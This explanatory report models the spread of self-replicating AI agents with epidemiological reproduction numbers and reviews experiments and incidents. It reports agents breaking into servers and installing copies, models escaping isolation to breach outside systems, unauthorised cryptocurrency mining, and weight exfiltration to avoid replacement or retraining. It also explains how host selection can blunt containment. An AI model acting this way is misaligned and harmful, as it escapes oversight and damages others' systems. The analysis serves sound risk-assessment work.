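# How AI agents that choose their hosts change reproduction numbers and containment

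## Reproduction numbers when hosts differ

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides on actions and carries them out through software tools. In test networks, some agents have installed working copies of themselves on other computers, and some of those copies have done the same. Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with the reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case produces. Spread can take off if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. When hosts differ, the number is calculated from a table of how many new cases each kind of host passes to each other kind, and the usual calculation treats that table as fixed. An agent that can compare computers and choose among them may change the table as it spreads, in which case estimating its spread and planning how to contain it require a different calculation.

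### What a copy consists of

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes model weights, application code and a runtime environment. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a capable model's weights fill many gigabytes. The runtime environment loads the weights and computes the model's output. The application code, often called a harness, passes that output to tools such as a command line and returns the results to the model.

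A self-copying model needs a machine with enough memory and processing power, often one with a GPU, a chip that performs many calculations in parallel. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran a model with 122 billion parameters on two data-centre GPUs, and models with 27 to 35 billion on one. Smaller models can run on more machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that a model with 9 billion parameters got itself or a similar model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested. They consider data-centre GPUs an obvious target for a self-copying model but not strictly necessary, since cheap devices such as television boxes may be enough.

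*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) explains that an agent built on a closed model copies its software and configuration but not the model's weights, and that each copy calls the model over the internet. Such a copy can run on a machine with no GPU, but it stops working if the company that serves the model cuts off its access.

A copy of an AI agent matters for population growth only if it can make further copies. The RepliBench tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore also check whether a new copy can repeat the replication task. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count a system as a new member of the population only when it can contribute to later attempts to add members. Weights that sit unused on a disk do not count, and neither does the spread of bad behaviour among agents that are already running. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026),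 in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, also treat that spread as an epidemic, but an unsafe strategy can spread without changing the number of agents. In this report, a host is a computer on which a copy runs or could run.

### When all hosts are alike

If every host is the same, one number, the reproduction number, describes the spread. van den Driessche (2017), in *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models*, defines it as the average number of secondary cases that one infected individual produces in a population where everyone else is susceptible. The estimates in her table range from 1.33 for influenza in South Africa in 2009 to 14.5 for measles in Ghana in the 1960s.

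The simplest version of Crawley and Tanaka's model gives the same quantity for AI agents. In each interval of time, a copy's attempt to replicate succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ copies on average. Over the same interval, a fraction μ of existing copies disappears because defenders find them or their computing budget runs out. The population grows when κq is larger than μ. Since a copy lasts 1/μ intervals on average, its reproduction number, R, is the κq/μ new copies it makes over its lifetime. With invented values of 0.1 for the success probability, two copies per success and a 25% loss per interval, R is 0.8. If defenders took twice as long to find each copy, the loss would fall to 12.5% and R would rise to 1.6, with no change in the agent's skill.

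R measures growth per generation, and each generation consists of the copies that the previous one made. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test run that reached 27 hosts over five generations. The speed of growth also depends on how long a generation takes. At R = 1.1, a population needs a little over seven generations to double, which could take hours or months. In one of Air and colleagues' experiments, the three successive copies took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, whereas Zhou and Freeman expect that a replicator on cheap devices might need days to double.

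An average doesn't show how much chance affects early spread, so epidemiologists usually model the first generations of cases as a branching process. Each case produces a random number of new cases, drawn independently from the same distribution, and R is the mean of that distribution.

### When hosts differ

A copy may get into one computer easily and last for months, but fail on another. A model can account for these differences by sorting hosts into types and letting the distribution of new copies depend on the type of host a copy occupies. Epidemiologists do the same with people. *Assortativity and the Probability of Epidemic Extinction*, a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic, uses a branching process with two types, children and adults.

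The averages go into a next-generation matrix, K. Its entry k_ij is the expected number of type-i hosts that one copy on a type-j host newly occupies, so column j describes the spread from one such copy. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990) introduced this approach in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0* and defined the reproduction number as the spectral radius of K, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. In the long run, cases multiply by this factor each generation.

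An invented example with two types shows why the matrix is worth the trouble.

| | From one copy on type 1 | From one copy on type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New copies on type 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| New copies on type 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| All new copies | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Copies cross between the two types of host, so the spread can continue even though neither type could sustain it alone. A copy on type 1 makes 0.5 further copies on type 1, and a copy on type 2 makes 0.5 on type 2. If only one type existed, 100 copies would lead to 50, then 25, and the spread would soon end.

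To find R, look for a mix of copies that one generation enlarges or shrinks without changing its proportions. Call the amounts v₁ and v₂. The mix must satisfy

0.5v₁ + 0.4v₂ = Rv₁

0.9v₁ + 0.5v₂ = Rv₂

The top line gives 0.4v₂ = (R − 0.5)v₁ and the bottom line gives 0.9v₁ = (R − 0.5)v₂. Multiplying the two equations cancels the amounts v₁ and v₂ and leaves (R − 0.5)² = 0.36. So R − 0.5 = ±0.6, and the eigenvalues are 1.1 and −0.1. The reproduction number is the larger one, R = 1.1.

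For any two-by-two matrix, Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, give the general formula

R = ½ [trace + √(trace² − 4 × determinant)]

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, here 1. The determinant is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.11. The formula gives ½(1 + √1.44), which is again 1.1.

The 0.36 is the product of the two cross entries, 0.4 and 0.9, and measures the round trip from one type to the other and back. If either cross entry is zero, R drops to 0.5, however large the other one is, because copies that cross over no longer lead to new copies in the type they came from.

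Following the generations one by one leads to the same place. The table counts only the new copies in each generation.

| Generation | Starting from 100 copies on type 1 | Growth factor | Starting from 100 copies on type 2 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 140 | 1.40 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 151 | 1.08 | 101 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 166 | 1.10 | 111 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 183 | 1.10 | 122 | 1.10 |

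An observer who saw only the first generation would wrongly conclude that the spread was explosive in one case and dying out in the other. This is why Diekmann and his co-authors rejected the first-generation count as a definition of R in 1990. The largest column total, 1.4 here, is only an upper limit on R.

The eigenvector gives the mix of host types that stays the same from one generation to the next. With R = 1.1, the top equation becomes 0.4v₂ = 0.6v₁, so in the long run 60% of new copies land on type 2 and 40% on type 1. Pellis, Ball and Trapman (2012), in *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures*, note that if the process survives, it settles into this mix whatever the type of the first case. (Their matrix has rows and columns swapped.) R is the average number of new copies each copy makes in this mix, since 40% of 1.4 plus 60% of 0.9 is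 1.1.

Although 60% of new copies land on type 2, a copy on type 1 contributes more to the spread. After four generations, the line that began on type 1 is 1.5 times as large as the one that began on type 2. The 60% is also a share of newly made copies, so if copies last longer on one type than on the other, the mix of machines occupied on a given day will be different.

Something similar happens with real diseases. In *Identifying Transmission Cycles at the Human-Animal Interface*, Funk, Nishiura and colleagues (2013) estimated a next-generation matrix for sleeping sickness around Bipindi in Cameroon, where tsetse flies carry the parasite between people and animals. They estimated a reproduction number of 0.5 for humans alone, 0.5 for domestic animals alone, 0.8 for wild animals alone and 1.1 for all of them together. These estimates are uncertain (the interval for wild animals alone reaches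 1.2), and they assume that flies move at random between species and that the disease had reached a steady level. Still, the central estimates suggest that no single group was keeping the disease going, so treating people alone would not have eliminated it there.

### The threshold and the role of chance

The threshold at 1 carries over from one type to many. According to Pellis and colleagues, a branching process with several types has some chance of lasting indefinitely if R is above 1, and none otherwise, provided that every type can eventually lead to every other. They also give the usual target for containment. If defenders block a share 1 − 1/R of all new cases, without regard to type, R comes down to 1. For R = 1.1 that share is about 9%. (Protection aimed at a single type calls for a different figure, the type reproduction number.)

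Being above the threshold does not guarantee an outbreak. The first copy may simply fail to make another. Wang and Valdano (2026), in *Redefining and estimating the early-phase reproduction ratio for epidemic outbreaks*, give an equation for the chance p_i that a single case of type i starts a lasting epidemic:

p_i = 1 − exp(−Σ_j k_ji p_j)

The sum is the expected number of new cases that start lasting epidemics, and the exponential is the chance that none do. The equation assumes that the number of new cases follows a Poisson distribution, which arises when many independent opportunities each have a small chance of success.

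In the two-type example, the chance of lasting spread is about 21% for a first copy on type 1 and 14% for a first copy on type 2. So a single copy fails to start lasting spread roughly four times in five, even though R is above 1. But with ten separate copies on type 1, there is about a 90% chance that at least one starts lasting spread, and an escape that dies out is poor evidence that R is below 1. If a few copies make most of the new ones, more lines die out early at the same R, and those that survive tend to have grown rapidly at the start.

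### The fixed matrix

Everything above assumes that K stays the same from one generation to the next. This requires, among other things, that unoccupied hosts remain plentiful. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts treat the change in the susceptible population as negligible during initial spread, and Wang and Valdano limit their model to the period before immunity or outside intervention changes the matrix.

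Another assumption is that copies do not affect one another. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes*, consider this reasonable early in an epidemic, when resources are practically unlimited. It may be less reasonable for AI agents. Crawley and Tanaka show that if copies work together and their joint success rate rises with their number, a small group can decline while a large group of the same agents grows. A reproduction number measured on a few copies would then be too low for a large population.

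The most important assumption here, which epidemiologists seldom need to state, is that whatever is spreading does not redirect itself in response to differences between hosts or to the defences it meets. This is usually a fair approximation for a pathogen over a short outbreak. People's contacts and immunity, rather than any choice by the virus, determine most of the matrix, and the virus itself often changes little over a few generations. The approximation sometimes fails, for example when a new variant appears or when frightened people stay at home, and modellers then estimate a new matrix.

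A preference for some hosts is a problem only when the pattern of attempts changes with circumstances. Tsetse flies bite some species more than others, and Funk and colleagues included the measured preferences in their matrix.

An agent that can compare hosts could change its reproduction number. Each column of K depends partly on the hosts, which determine how often an attempt succeeds, and partly on how a copy divides its attempts among them. If the copy can change that division, there is a set of possible matrices, one for each choice policy, meaning a rule for how copies on each type of host divide their attempts. Hahn and colleagues describe the corresponding mathematical step from an ordinary branching process, in which each type follows a fixed random pattern, to a branching Markov decision process, in which a controller picks among several patterns for each individual. A reproduction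 number estimated from past spread therefore describes the policy in use at the time, and another policy may have a higher one.

A defence can reduce R less when copies choose their hosts. Suppose, in the two-type example, that defenders make half of the type-2 hosts impossible to occupy. If copies keep to a fixed pattern of attempts, the second row of the matrix halves, from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.45, 0.25), and R falls from 1.1 to 0.82, so the spread dies out. Now suppose that copies notice the failures and turn to type 1 instead, where they make up half of the lost copies. The second row is still halved, but the first rises from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.725, 0.525). R is then 1.03, so the spread can still take off.

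The gap can be wider when the best hosts are rare. In a hypothetical population, 70% of machines are hardened servers (type A), 28% are ordinary servers (type B) and 2% are neglected GPU servers (type C). A copy that targets only hosts of the type it runs on makes an average of 0.2 new copies on type A, 0.5 on type B and 2.4 on type C. Under blind spread, in which copies try hosts in proportion to how common they are, only one attempt in fifty reaches a GPU server. A copy that could recognise GPU servers might send every attempt to them, where the average of 2.4 new copies is well above the threshold of 1.

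## Checking whether AI agents choose where to copy themselves

The GPU servers in the invented example push R above 1 only if copies can find them and prefer them. To judge whether real agents would do this, we need to ask separately whether an agent can replicate, whether it selects among the hosts it can reach, and whether it would replicate without being told to. Most experiments have measured the ability to replicate, and several have looked for unprompted attempts. Researchers have studied selection much less, although it is the one of the three that would change the matrix.

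### How often replication succeeds

In the earliest experiments, the agent already had access to the place where its copy would go, so it did not have to break in, a step at which real spread may often fail. Researchers at Fudan University ran ten trials each with a model from Meta, which copied itself in 50% of them, and a model from Alibaba, which did so in 90%, according to TweakTown's *Experts left terrified after AI self-replicates without human assistance*. In a later Fudan study, which Air and colleagues summarise, a smaller Alibaba model succeeded 70% of the time. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a commentary on the first study, accepts that the agents copied their weights and software to other filesystems and adapted to errors, but notes that they fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

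RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) breaks an agent's ability to copy itself into four parts: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights, installing copies on other machines and staying there for long periods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of passing within ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. UK AISI found that leading models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. It did not claim that a model that passed every component could complete the whole sequence. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), gives each model an "R-score" for its performance on five tasks. This score measures ability and is unrelated to the reproduction number.

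Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence, from breaking into a server to starting a working copy on it. They ran more than 1,000 experiments in all. The table shows results for the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Started a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
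| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, but GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of runs. The older Claude models failed after breaking in. Opus 4, for example, took control of the server every time but nearly always failed to get a copy running. The samples are small, so the 95% interval for Qwen3.6-27B is wide, from about 22% to 47%. The newest model in the study dates from March or April 2026, and the leading companies have released stronger ones since.

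Nobody outside Anthropic can copy Claude's weights, so Opus 4.6 installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead of itself. If that copy attacked another server, it would do so with Qwen's abilities, so a chain that Opus 4.6 started would continue at something like Qwen's rate rather than at 81%.

To study chains of copies, Air and colleagues saved the state of a successful copy, restarted it and gave it a new target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The decline does not prove that copies get worse, because the targets differed, and most of the intermediate abilities held up. If each copy had only one attempt, a chain of three copies would occur about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). Copies that can try again would do better, so the success rate per attempt is not a reproduction number.

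In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt and copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with no human help. The experimenters stopped it after the third copy. This run shows that an unassisted chain is possible but gives little evidence of how often one would happen.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Jonas Guan and colleagues let agents spread more freely. They released one agent into an isolated network of 33 hosts, let it and its copies run for seven days, and repeated the experiment 15 times. The agents used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. On average, they took full control of 23.1 hosts and installed copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. A typical run reached the fifth generation, and two runs reached the seventh. Individual attempts to gain full control succeeded only 44% of the time,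 but other copies could try again. Once an agent controlled a host, it installed a copy 88% of the time, using purpose-built tools.

These figures do not give a value of R. A constant R above 1 would produce accelerating growth, but the number of occupied hosts rose roughly linearly at first and then slowed. Acceleration would be hard to see in a network of only 33 hosts. Averaging over a whole run does not help either, because every new copy has one parent. A run with one original agent and 20.4 new copies therefore averages 20.4/21.4, or about 0.95, new copies per agent, however fast the early spread was.

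Guan and colleagues also saved hardware in the main runs by using a shared pool of GPUs to supply the model's output to every copy, which affects the result. They tested separately whether an agent could set up the model on a newly occupied GPU host, and agents succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts.

Anthropic's work on self-replication used much weaker machines. Zhou and Freeman set up eight emulated Android devices and made the break-in step easy. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one. No other open-weight model in the test could finish the sequence without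 GLM-5.2's help.

In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap television boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens per second. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) At present, no model that fits on cheap devices can complete the sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

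Copies of a 9-billion-parameter model left notes for their successors, and the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. If copies learn in this way, the entries of the matrix K can grow from one generation to the next instead of staying fixed, even when the agents never choose among hosts. An estimate from the first generation would then be too low for later ones.

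### What the agents chose

Air and colleagues chose the hosts in their experiments, and the agents worked out how to get in and install the copy. The prompt named the target, and at each step of a chain the next server appeared under the same name. Palisade's simulator of this kind of spread also leaves out the agents' choice of host, since it assumes an unlimited supply of targets.

In Guan and colleagues' network, each stage of an attack had a budget of steps, and an agent that used up its budget without getting in went back to looking for hosts and selected a different one. Agents reserved a host before starting on it so that two copies would not work on it at once. They skipped hosts that already had a copy, told new copies which targets remained, and shared findings that might help elsewhere.

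Much of this behaviour came from the harness rather than the model. Guan and colleagues added rules that made the agent give up on failing approaches because the model otherwise persisted with them. They mention automatically filtering targets and assessing a host's hardware among the problems they dealt with, but withhold the details to avoid helping attackers. The experiment therefore shows a system that changes its approach after failing, but not a language model comparing kinds of host and choosing the best one for itself.

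When estimating R, it may not matter much whether the switching comes from the model or the harness, because whoever builds such an agent supplies both, and even simple switching can weaken a defence, as it did in the two-type example. But defenders can predict the effects of a rule in the harness more easily than those of a free choice.

The natural place to look for a preference would be the five of the 33 hosts that represented GPU machines, because a copy on one of these can run the model itself and supply output to copies on weaker machines. But the shared pool was available throughout the main runs, so occupying a GPU host brought less advantage than it would elsewhere. Every host also had at least one weakness, and a week gave the agents time to try most of them. Under those conditions, an agent's preference among hosts makes little difference.

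An agent could have benefited from choosing easier targets, because the success rate for gaining full control ranged from 34% to 72% depending on the category of weakness. The study reports how well agents did against each category, but not whether they learned to seek out the easier ones. Zhou and Freeman's network provides even less evidence about this, because its eight devices were much alike and the agent reached nearly all of them.

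Zhou and Freeman expect self-copying models to rely on widely available and relatively insecure hardware, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. This could happen even if the agents don't choose their hosts. Copies that happen to land on easy hosts leave more descendants there, so after a few generations most copies may be on easy hosts, just as the two-type example settled into a 60:40 mix under a fixed matrix. A concentration of copies on one host type is therefore poor evidence that agents prefer it.

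A better test would compare all copying attempts, including failed ones, with the hosts that agents could reach. In the invented population, blind spread would send 2% of attempts to GPU servers, or about four in 200. If the attempts were independent, the probability of 12 or more in 200 going there under blind spread would be below one in a thousand, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for that result.

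Counting every attempt would bias the comparison, however. Agents get into easy hosts quickly but fail repeatedly at difficult ones, so the difficult hosts appear more popular than they are. Guan and colleagues had the same problem when calculating success rates for different kinds of weakness, and addressed it by averaging host by host. For a test of choice, counting only each copy's first attempt would be simpler. The test would also need many separate runs, because copies that share findings or reserve targets are not independent.

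A preference alone would not show that the matrix changes, because a fixed matrix can include a constant preference. The experimenters would have to change conditions during the experiment, for example by protecting most of the GPU servers halfway through, and see whether copying attempts moved elsewhere.

Detecting long-range planning requires another test, in which the easiest host to enter is not the best one to occupy. In the two-type example, a copy on type 1 leaves more descendants than a copy on type 2. An agent that planned ahead would therefore choose a type-1 host even if its chance of getting in were somewhat lower, whereas an agent that considered only its next success would choose the easier type-2 host. None of the experiments described here included such a test.

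### Replication without instructions

Air and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability to replicate from its propensity, meaning whether it tries to. In their experiments, they told the agent to copy itself. The Fudan researchers also instructed their model to replicate, including in a scenario called "shutdown avoidance", where they set it up to detect an approaching shutdown and make a copy first.

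*Dive into the Agent Matrix* comes closer to testing propensity. It placed 21 models under operational pressure, in situations where extra copies could be useful, with access to a cluster of machines. More than half of the models tried to replicate. This is evidence that an agent may copy itself as a means to some other end. It is weaker evidence about how agents choose hosts, because the software that manages such a cluster normally decides which machine runs each new copy.

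Air and colleagues also cite two experiments from 2024 that gave models both a reason and a means to copy their weights. In one, by Meinke and colleagues, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an external server after learning that their developers would replace them. In the other, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took the opportunity to copy its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

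Without such triggers, UK AISI's evaluations had produced no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, according to its report cited by Air and colleagues, even as measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Many models also declined when asked. GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of runs, while Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs at the first step of the chain, none at the second and 78% at the third. Refusal rates that vary this much with the task are hard to include in a forecast, and Air and colleagues note that people can remove safety training from open-weight models.

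The most serious incident so far began in July 2026, during tasks OpenAI had assigned to test the hacking abilities of several models under reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

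Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to complete their evaluations. OpenAI also found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment.

Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* quotes Hugging Face as describing thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (isolated environments for running programs), with control of the operation moving from place to place. An agent's activity can move between sandboxes while the model that directs it stays on its original servers. This kind of movement resembles spread but does not add self-sufficient copies to a population.

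The incident is more informative about selection, because the models targeted Hugging Face's systems, which were outside the test environment, while pursuing a task. So agents can choose their own targets when those seem useful. The incident doesn't show whether they would choose hosts for their copies with similar care.

Each of Anthropic's own incidents involved a single instance of Claude, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. In some cases the model tried to stop the task. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, scientists linked with Alibaba reported in a December 2025 study that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.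 Hacking was apparently not its assignment. Mining takes computing power, which a self-copying agent would also need.

An agent's propensity to copy itself mainly affects how often spread begins, so it matters less for estimating R. Once an agent with a harness and a goal of spreading is running, R depends on how well it copies itself and which hosts it tries. A person could also deploy a self-copying agent on purpose, which Air and colleagues treat as a threat in its own right.

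### The dispute over realism

Critics of these experiments mostly accept the results but doubt that they would carry over to real networks. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said the outcome might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

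The researchers acknowledge much of this. Air and colleagues' targets each had one simple weakness and no defensive layers, and the agent found login details in places where real applications rarely keep them. Guan and colleagues used a network with no active defence software and call its density of vulnerable hosts artificial. They did not set out to test whether an agent could find a few weak machines among many hardened ones.

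Air and colleagues reply that AI's ability to break into systems is advancing independently, and that their main contribution is the copying that follows a successful break-in. Guan and colleagues attribute most of their agents' failures to badly formed code, which they expect to improve as models do. Casanova-Mazet, whom Live Science interviewed about the Palisade study, thought the trend was what was new, with the success rate of Anthropic's models rising from 6% to 81% within a year. That is a persuasive reason not to treat today's success rates as fixed, but nobody can tell from these experiments how much lower the rates would be on well-defended targets than on poorly defended ones.

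Air and colleagues believe that finding suitable hosts is probably the main bottleneck for spread outside the laboratory, because only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and fewer still would be both reachable and vulnerable. Their agents started with the target's name, so the experiments did not test this search. This gap matters more for agents that choose their hosts, because the advantage of choosing comes largely from rare hosts. If an agent has to examine fifty machines to find one GPU server, the search could use up much of that advantage.

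Critics can also point to the network traffic that copying creates. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, which would take more than 13 hours to upload at 20 megabits per second. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that internet providers could notice large files passing between devices that do not normally communicate, and that Anthropic's researchers suggest quarantining the affected customers.

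Air and colleagues agree that large transfers and unusual GPU activity can be observed. But such transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI models, and making a copy took only 30 to 60 minutes in their tests, whereas they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Both sides may be right about different machines, since a transfer of many gigabytes is slow and conspicuous between household devices but can be fast and ordinary between GPU servers. Monitoring traffic may therefore give the least protection on the hosts where a copy would do best.

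Smaller models on cheap devices reduce the traffic, but they are slower and less capable. Even a network the size of Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end data-centre GPUs, according to Stanciuc.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work technically interesting but thought its presentation was somewhat exaggerated, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate*, which draws on Reuters' reporting. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Reuters that the scenario is a possibility worth studying but that its probability is unknown. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a model running on many devices without a central service would be much harder to stop.

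Whether spread can take off depends on the reproduction number, R, so knowing that total computing power is small or that copying is slow is not enough to tell. But slow copying can lower R by giving defenders time to remove a copy before it makes others.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for agents copying themselves when instructed to, and weakest for the planning they would need to benefit fully from choosing their hosts.

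| Behaviour | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a working copy when told to | Several research groups, on soft targets | Shown |
| Copies that make further copies | Air and colleagues; *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* | Shown |
| Trying another host after failure | *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, with rules in the harness | Shown |
| Trying to replicate without instructions | Situations that gave the model a reason | Shown under pressure |
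| Favouring some host types for their properties | Selection of targets in the OpenAI incident, which concerned break-ins | Plausible, not measured |
| Planning over host types several generations ahead | No direct test | Not shown |

"Not shown" reflects what the experiments tested more than what the agents can do. Choosing a GPU server over a hardened one seems fairly easy for an agent that can break into either, and a developer could write that preference into the harness anyway. Planning over generations is harder because the agent would have to know how many descendants a copy on each type of host tends to leave, and a new copy in an unfamiliar network has little information about that.

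A careful estimate of R should therefore allow for switching after failure and cover both blind spread and spread by agents that favour the best hosts. The published success rates are not yet in the right form for this. Most compare different models on the same target, while the calculation requires one agent's success rates on different types of host.

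## Sorting hosts into types and filling in the matrix

When an analyst estimates K directly from past spread, its entries reflect both the hosts' characteristics and the agent's past choice of targets. The analyst has to separate the two to find out what happens when the agent chooses different targets.

### Separating the choice from the hosts

Each entry of the matrix is a product of three factors:

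k_ij = s_i p_ij m_j

Here m_j is the average number of attempts a copy on a type-j host makes before defenders remove it, p_ij is the share of those attempts it aims at type i, and s_i is the chance that an attempt on a type-i host succeeds. A copy that makes five attempts, aims 20% of them at one type and succeeds in 10% of those spreads to 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 hosts of that type on average.

The success rate s depends on the target, while m depends on the host the copy already occupies. A new choice policy changes only p. Most defences also act mainly on one factor. Patching lowers s, faster detection lowers m, and dividing a network into isolated segments limits the values p can take.

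Models of insect-borne disease make the same separation. *Exploring the influence of competition on arbovirus invasion risk in communities* (Dimas Martins, ten Bosch and Heesterbeek, 2022) models West Nile virus in two kinds of mosquito and two species of bird. Each kind of mosquito has a weight, λ, for its preference for one bird species over the other. If that species has N₃ members and the other has N₄, it receives a share λN₃/(λN₃ + N₄) of that mosquito's bites. A weight of 1 means no preference, and a weight of 10 divides the bites as if the species were ten times as common. R varies widely with the mosquitoes' preferences, even though the two bird species differ only slightly.

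Turner, Bowers and Baylis (2013), in *Two-Host, Two-Vector Basic Reproduction Ratio (R0) for Bluetongue*, also separate preference from abundance and the chance of infection. They study a virus that midges carry between sheep and cattle, and find that ignoring the midges' preferences can underestimate R, unless the preferred animal is a poorer host or more common.

A copy that runs a stronger model, or that is already inside the target's network, may succeed more often than other copies. In that case, s needs a separate value for each pair of types. The formula counts one new copy per success. If a success adds κ copies on average, as Crawley and Tanaka allow, every entry must be multiplied by κ.

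A single discovery during an outbreak can also raise the success rate s for many hosts at once. In one run of the 33-host experiment in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the researchers had mistakenly packaged a file of administrator passwords with the agent. The agent found the passwords and shared them with other copies, and spread accelerated sharply. The researchers left this run out of their main results.

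### An invented population of three types

The hypothetical population of hardened, ordinary and neglected GPU servers illustrates the method. All of its values are invented.

| Host type | Share of hosts | Success rate, s | Attempts per copy, m | Within-type reproduction number, R_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hardened servers | 70% | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 |
| B: ordinary servers | 28% | 0.10 | 5 | 0.5 |
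| C: neglected GPU servers | 2% | 0.40 | 6 | 2.4 |

The last column follows from the formula. A copy that aims only at its own type has p_ii = 1, so R_i = s_i m_i. A copy on a hardened server has time for ten attempts on other hardened servers, but only one in 50 succeeds.

Under blind spread, p_ij is simply the share of hosts that belong to type i. This gives the following matrix.

| | From one copy on A | From one copy on B | From one copy on C |
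|---|---|---|---|
| New copies on A | 0.140 | 0.070 | 0.084 |
| New copies on B | 0.280 | 0.140 | 0.168 |
| New copies on C | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| All new copies | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.300 |

The columns differ in size but not in proportions. Wherever the parent is, 28% of its new copies land on A, 56% on B and 16% on C. This mix is therefore stable from the first generation onwards, and R is the average number of new copies per copy within it:

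R = 0.28 × 0.50 + 0.56 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.328

Averaging the within-type reproduction numbers, weighted by how common each type is, gives the same answer: 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 2.4 = 0.328. At this rate, 100 copies lead to about 33 new ones, then 11, and the spread soon ends. GPU servers make up 2% of the hosts but receive 16% of the new copies, only because they are easy to enter.

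The shortcut works for any policy that is the same on every host, with shares of attempts in place of shares of hosts. Suppose that copies give GPU servers a weight of λ and treat the other two types alike. R reaches 1 at λ = 25, when about a third of attempts go to GPU servers, although no host has become easier to enter. (Finding the highest R that any policy can reach takes a further calculation.)

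### Which hosts belong together

*Modelling West Nile virus transmission risk in Europe* distinguishes three types of mosquito but puts all birds into one type, since types only need to reflect differences that affect transmission.

When agents choose their hosts, two hosts belong in different types if they differ in s or m and an agent could tell them apart. If an agent cannot recognise the better hosts in advance, it cannot target them, and an average describes the group well enough.

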